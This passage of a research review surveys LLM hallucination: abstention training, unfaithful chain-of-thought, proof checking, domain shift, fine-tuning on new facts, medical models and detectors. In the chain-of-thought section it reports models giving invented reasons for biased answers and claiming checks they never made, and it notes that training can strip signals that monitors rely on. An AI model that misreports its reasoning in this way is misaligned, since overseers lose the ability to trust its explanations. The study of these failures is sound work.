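Li and Gu used the payphone question alone. They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not. They then trained the original, without the instruction, to give the same next-token probabilities as the copy. Qwen3-4B's success on unanswerable questions changed as follows:

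| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Ten rounds of training on one question can't have taught the model much about history or graduate-level science, yet it also got better at abstaining in those subjects. This supports the view that the model could already detect missing information but had learned to ignore it. The instruction alone accounts for most of the improvement, which supports the same view.

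The choice of question matters, however. Four other single questions raised the score to between 80 and 83 per cent, but two complicated puzzles had almost no effect. The payphone training also made the model decline 3.2 per cent of answerable questions, while the original model had declined none.

### Reasons that did not decide the answer

The chain in the payphone case at least shows where the answer came from, but a chain can also hide this. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such cases without planting hints or trick wording. They asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another, and the same question with the films swapped. One answer has to be yes and the other no, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once.

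Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The reasoning given for one of these wrong answers was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. That rule would also have made the hemispheres irrelevant to the first question.

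The study covers 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. A pair counts as unfaithful only if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy differs by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leans towards yes or towards no by at least 5 per cent across all questions of that kind, for example all those about film dates.
- The question it gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer goes against that leaning.

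GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5 per cent of pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.4 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 0.37 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two such pairs, or 0.04 per cent, with a short reasoning budget and a slightly higher rate with the longest budget. With the short budget it often declined to answer for lack of information, while some of the longer chains ended with invented reasons for a yes or a no.

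Some of these cases may be ordinary error. Swapping the names in a question could change which facts the model recalls, so it might reason faithfully from two different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their best evidence against it is that the model changed its argument while keeping the same facts in 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs (the median across models). They could also partly predict the model's leaning from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

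But in another 52 per cent, the argument stayed the same even though the facts changed. The researchers think the model selected facts to suit its answer, because its errors match its general leaning. This is reasonable evidence of a bias, but the bias could also affect which date the model recalls, in which case the chain would accurately reflect what the model recalled.

Ambiguous questions also make the lowest rates less reliable. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 per cent, which fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs, or nearly 100, are still ambiguous, while DeepSeek-R1's rate amounts to only about 18 pairs. Ambiguity could therefore account for many of the cases in the best models, but not for most of GPT-4o-mini's roughly 650.

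A low rate doesn't prove honest reasoning either, because the test detects only biases that make a model contradict itself. A model could still give consistent answers for reasons that its chain of thought leaves out.

The same study found a different kind of misleading chain in problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem is to find all whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*b*<sup>*n*</sup> = 4*c*<sup>*n*</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully and concluded that only *n* = 1 works. The answer is right, but the chain contains no such examination, and one failed example can't rule out infinitely many others. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid.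 In all three pairs of models tested, the reasoning version took fewer of these shortcuts than the ordinary one.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar problems with ordinary prompts. It tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt. Some reasoning chains gave a wrong reason for a choice, and others left out an important part of the decision. Training can make this worse. Yu and colleagues cite work in which penalising long chains removed signs that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy.

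An invalid step or a contradiction in a chain of thought is therefore a good reason to distrust the answer. A chain with no apparent errors is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because it may have had little to do with how the model reached that answer.

### What a proof checker can settle

Despite these errors, models have done mathematics at the highest level. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof showed that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a committee of outside experts accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional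 Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

In Lean, each step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. A model can't replace a step with a claim that it has examined the constraints carefully, because no rule permits that. A proof that passes the checker contains no invalid steps, however long it is. The checker also confirms that the steps prove the exact statement at the top of the proof. The finished argument is valid however the model found it, even if it guessed the answer and worked backwards.

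Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the user had in mind. Yu and colleagues warn that a program translating a problem into formal language may silently repair flaws in the problem. Suppose a model translates the defective blackboard problem and adds the missing condition that the list starts with 1. Lean would certify that the erased number is 7, although the user's problem has no single answer. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

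A checker accepts a false premise about the world just as easily, because it can confirm what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true. The Yang–Mills proof shows that the theory makes mathematical sense, but only experiments can show whether real particles behave as it predicts. If the pharmacy's tablets are 125 mg but a model assumes they are 250 mg, Lean will still confirm that 21 of them are enough for a week, and the patient would run out after three and a half days.

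## What happens when a model moves to a new domain

A language model is usually more reliable on the kinds of text it trained on most. The cleanest measurements of this effect come from machine translation, where researchers can choose which text a system trains on and which text it is tested on.

### Fluent translations of the wrong sentence

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on software texts, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. The system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". This is good English and would fit in the training text, but it has nothing to do with the German.

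One of the researchers judged 100 translations from each domain without seeing which system had produced them. A translation counted as hallucinated if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the meaning of the source.

| Translator | Hallucinated, medical text | Hallucinated, average of the four other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Human (the published translation) | 2% | 2% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
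| Older statistical system | 1% | 4% |

The statistical system, which pieced its translations together from stored phrases, also did badly on unfamiliar text, but its failures were easier to see. Only 2 per cent of its Koran translations were fluent, compared with 36 per cent of the neural system's.

To check whether the new texts were harder to translate, Müller and colleagues trained another neural system on all five domains and compared BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 25.3 to 62.3 for law and from 17.1 to 44.7 for software, so most of the difficulty in those domains came from the training text. The scores for the Koran and the subtitles rose from 1.1 and 3.4 but stayed below 20, so those texts are probably also harder to translate.

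Unknown words explain only part of the failure. About a fifth of the words in the software test never appeared in the medical training text. That share was slightly higher than for the Koran or the subtitles, yet the system translated software far better than either.

### Why the system does not recover from a bad start

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found similar rates using the same medical training data, with 1 to 2 per cent on medical text and 33 to 35 per cent on text from other domains. They trace part of the problem to a difference between training, where the system continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own output. Dziri and colleagues suspected the same problem in dialogue models.

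One of their German test sentences means "do not listen to those who deny the truth". The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a stock warning from medicine leaflets. "Do not" is a reasonable start, but the system then apparently completed an English phrase it had learned, without using the rest of the source.

To test this explanation, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the system gave to the words of a correct translation and to those of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equal, so a translation that started wrong lost almost no further ground to the correct one. On medical text, the correct opening had a much larger advantage, so wrong starts were rare.

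This also explains why one version of the system hallucinated more when it considered more candidate translations. Translation systems usually keep several partial translations as they work and return the one with the highest overall probability. This version hallucinated in 27 per cent of cases when it kept one candidate, 33 per cent with four and 39 per cent with 50. Keeping more candidates retains more translations that start badly, and some of them finish with the highest probability.

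Wang and Sennrich then used a training method that avoids the gap. The system writes whole translations of its own during training, and the method rewards those closest to the human version. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35 to 29 per cent in one version of the system and from 33 to 26 per cent in another. The drop is good evidence that the gap contributes to hallucination, but about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained.

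### What is new to a model that has read the web

These translation systems had seen only medical text. Today's chatbots have trained on laws, scriptures, subtitles and software manuals, so few subjects are completely new to them, but the amount of text varies enormously by subject. That is probably why GPT-5 did so much worse in Elixir than in Python in the programming part of *HalluHard*. A stronger model can nearly close such a gap, since Fan and colleagues report rates of 35.0 per cent in Elixir and 30.0 per cent in Python for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

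*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) points out that models train on few patient records because hospitals cannot publish them. A model may therefore have been trained on many medical textbooks but hardly any ward notes.

Specialist conventions cause errors even when the words are familiar. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examines summaries of reports on removing blood clots from the brain's arteries. The models hallucinated at rates of 23 to 25 per cent. About 45 per cent of the hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on, and 31 per cent which vessel the doctors had reopened. Radiologists label the segments with short codes such as M1, A1 and P2, so one wrong character can indicate a different artery.

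A domain's conventions can also cause checking errors. Suppose a patient says "I've taken metformin for my sugar for years" and the model's note records type 2 diabetes. Most doctors would accept that inference, but a checker that requires the diagnosis to be stated in the conversation would reject it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict tests of clinical notes overstate hallucination for this reason.

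New events also create unfamiliar material. According to *Med-HEAL* (2026), treatment guidelines and drug approvals keep changing, which can quickly make a medically trained model out of date. Such a model might recommend an outdated dose, or make up a dose for a drug approved after its training ended.

In languages with little written text, a new topic is often a new domain. Romansh, a Swiss language, has about 40,000 native speakers, and much of its translated text is official. Müller and colleagues trained a German-to-Romansh system on legal text and press releases. The system's BLEU score was 52.5 on similar text but 18.9 on blog posts. Researchers have paid little attention to such languages in medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, 87 per cent of which used only English text.

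### Whether the field matters or only how rare the fact is

Models often hallucinate more in one field than in another, but the cause may be the choice of test questions rather than the field. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of common facts and 60 per cent of rare facts wrong in every field. If half the medical questions in a test concern rare facts but only a tenth of the geography questions do, the error rates will be 35 and 15 per cent. Medicine will look much harder, even though the model is equally accurate in both fields on facts of the same rarity.

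Fan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with 350 short questions, in seven sets of 50. The arts had one set on real but obscure works from local galleries and one on works that do not exist. Research had one set on real papers with fewer than 50 citations and one on invented titles. Geography, history and science had one set each, on extremely obscure or invented facts.

One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents an invented work called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". As noted in the section on reasoning, models declined to answer more often when the work was invented, perhaps because they had learned just enough about the real works to guess. This explanation fits the traced cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the refusal.

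The researchers found no sign that hallucination depended on the field. But with only 50 questions in a set, a rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The geography, history and science sets also mixed obscure facts with invented ones, which makes the sets hard to compare if models respond to the two so differently.

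Other tests show large differences between fields without controlling for rarity. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93 per cent of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5 per cent of answers to common-sense questions, but the two kinds of question are unlikely to be equally difficult. In the main part of *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 Thinking without search hallucinated more than twice as often in medicine as in law. However, some of the legal questions came from bar examinations and needed only well-known rules.

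Search provides a rough test of the two explanations, because it makes rare facts easier to find but doesn't change the field. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rates in the four *HalluHard* subjects became nearly equal, which supports the rarity explanation. GPT-5.2's rates remained unequal, perhaps because it could not open some of the papers.

Whether a model can recall a single fact probably depends mainly on how rare that fact is in its training text. Rarity explains much less when the model already has the document. The legal research tool that described a Nebraska court as overruling the US Supreme Court had enough text, but it failed to apply a basic rule about which courts outrank others. Short factual questions like Fan and colleagues' would not reveal such errors. A better test of recall would match questions from several fields by how often their answers appear in the training text.

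### Training a model on new facts

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on text from the new field, which teaches it the field's style and formats but can also damage what it had already learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this using Google's PaLM 2 and simple questions, such as where a place is. They asked the model each question many times, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if it always did when choosing the most likely tokens. Other facts fell in between. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested the copies on other questions.

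The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. With longer training, it learned them all and began to get facts wrong that it had known before. The table shows two of the copies, one trained on facts the model had sometimes got right and the other on unknown facts.

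| Facts used for training | Test questions | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right before | All | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Sometimes right before | Highly known only | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Unknown | Highly known only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Across the mixtures, a straight line described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*.

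Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are known and half are unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6 per cent when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4 per cent when it has fitted both.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models. Accuracy on old facts first rose to 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 new ones. Accuracy did not fall in this way when they trained the model only on facts it already had.

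One possible reason is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names blended from real cities, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. In between were blended names with one or two parts replaced by random characters. After 10,000 new facts of each kind, the losses on old facts were as follows:

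| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model (1 = identical) | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended city names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the model were only learning to guess, all four kinds should have done similar damage. With a million new facts, blended names cost 39 points and random identifiers no more than 4. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation *k*, a list of numbers, and a training step on a new subject changes the scores of possible answers for an old one by

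*η* × *A* × (*k*<sub>new</sub> · *k*<sub>old</sub>).

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step, and *A* depends on how closely the possible answer resembles the one in the training example. The last term measures the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier overlaps little with Milan, so training on one has little effect on the model's answers about Milan.

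This is discouraging for specialised training, since the new drugs in a medical dataset have names that resemble those of existing drugs. Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of the damage by keeping a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalising the model when its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without it, and its score on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

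The total share of new facts may also matter less than how they are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave models invented biographies with four attributes, such as a person's university and subject of study. When every fact about one attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts seriously reduced accuracy if the training set had no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts near the end of training reversed much of the loss. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), however, reports that mixing in old facts only partly prevents the loss.

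### Fewer unsupported claims, but more refusals

Ordinary instruction data contain many facts in each answer, so they are messier than these tests. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split such answers into claims and checked which ones a small Qwen model could already recall. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, changing only which factual claims they kept in the answers. Each version had to write biographies of 500 people:

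| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model refused to write 43 per cent of them. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from skipping people about whom it would have made mistakes. All three versions saw the same number of refusals in training, so this result does not come from seeing more of them. A more likely reason is that the training data was consistent, with answers containing only facts the model could recall and refusals where it could not recall them.

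The drop from 100 to 50 per cent caused nearly all the harm, which doesn't fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. But Gekhman and Kaplan and their colleagues counted old facts that a model could no longer produce, while Becker and colleagues mainly measured how far a model goes beyond its knowledge. Fine-tuning could easily cause both problems, and a method that prevents forgetting may not stop a model from guessing.

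Fine-tuning does not reliably teach a model new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a specialised domain answered up to 80 per cent of questions that resembled its training data, but none about new entities with uncommon names. For a hospital that wants a model to use its own drug list, retrieving the list when a question is asked is safer than fine-tuning the model on it.

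### From general text to medical records

General models can make errors on clinical material such as prescriptions. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests four leading models on Indian outpatient prescriptions. The model has to report what the prescription contains and give each medicine's generic name, which is never printed on it. GPT-5.6 made 600 fabrications about medicines, an average of one per run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 530. For all four models, most of these errors were wrong generic names.

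Suppose a doctor prescribes the blood-pressure drug amlodipine under the brand name "Corvanil" (invented for this example). A model that has not learned the brand might write "carvedilol", a different heart drug whose name resembles the brand's. Looking the brand up in an Indian drug database or leaving the field blank would prevent this error. Better handwriting recognition would not, because the model has read the prescription correctly.

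Results on medical examination questions are a poor guide to how models handle real clinical records. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest models were unreliable on everyday records. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. A model that works in one hospital may do worse in another, but only two of the 30 studies in a review cited by the paper tested a model on data from a different institution.

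The evidence conflicts on whether specialised medical models do better than general ones. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that a median of 76.6 per cent of general models' responses were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3 per cent for medical models. The medical models were 3.5 points ahead on ordinary accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. The review attributes the medical models' higher hallucination rate to narrow training, which it suggests makes a model overconfident in its field.

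Medical models are often older or smaller than the general models they are compared with. For this reason, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns against concluding that medical training is ineffective, although it found most medical models no better than several general ones. Comparing models of equal size is fairer. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) did this for two pairs of models that interpret medical images, and the general model did better on every type of image. The models in one pair, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, come from different developers, though, so they differ in more than medical training.

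The most informative comparison is between a medical model and the general model it was built from. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), MedGemma hallucinated less than its base model, Gemma 3, in every category of error. Across all the models tested, the hallucination rate was 64 per cent for the medical models and 67 per cent for the others. Both rates are high because the researchers chose many prompts that had made earlier models hallucinate. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reviewers who compared clinical summaries by GPT-4o and a small medical model preferred the medical model's factual accuracy in 47 per cent of cases and GPT-4o's in 25 per cent.

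So medical training can help, at least with tasks close to the training material, but a model labelled as medical won't necessarily make fewer errors. Its hallucination rate also doesn't show how dangerous those errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that most tests count an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol the same, even though a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

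### Detectors that do not transfer

A hospital could add a detector to catch these errors, but detectors have trouble with new domains too. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of certain neurons were enough to predict whether a model would hallucinate. Vaddi and Vaddi trained such detectors separately on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code, with 1,000 questions from each, and tested every detector on all six. They did this for each of five small open models.

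AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors averaged 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563, little better than guessing, on the others.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, but their own checks make this less certain. When they retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random starting point, on average fewer than half of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both, so the choice of neurons is unstable even within one domain. The tasks also differ in more than subject. In the finance test the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and in the code test whether a program is vulnerable, so many of the "hallucinations" are classification errors. The practical finding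 still holds, because a buyer cares whether the detector works, not which neurons it uses.

None of the detectors tested in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) did better than chance on unfamiliar data. *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors also fall to near-random accuracy when they are moved from one model to another. A company that upgrades its chatbot may therefore need a new detector as well.

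Some detectors do transfer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes one that disturbs the model's input and measures how the internal activity responds. After training on trivia questions, it averaged about 0.72 on DROP, a reading comprehension test. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), two of five published detectors transferred fairly well across six sources of questions, but one of them scored only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP. A score below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. None of the five scored above 0.53 on questions about company finances.

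Training on more varied material may be the best remedy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested simple classifiers of true and false statements on a large Llama model. Each scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, but some failed badly on other kinds, one scoring 0.28. A classifier trained on all the kinds did well on each. The model's activity therefore contains a signal common to them all, though a classifier trained on only one kind may not learn it.

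A detector can rank answers equally well in two domains and still be much less useful in the one where hallucinations are rarer, because a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, as with the reference checkers. Before relying on a detector, a hospital should have its staff label a few hundred of its own summaries to test the detector and find out how common hallucinations are there.
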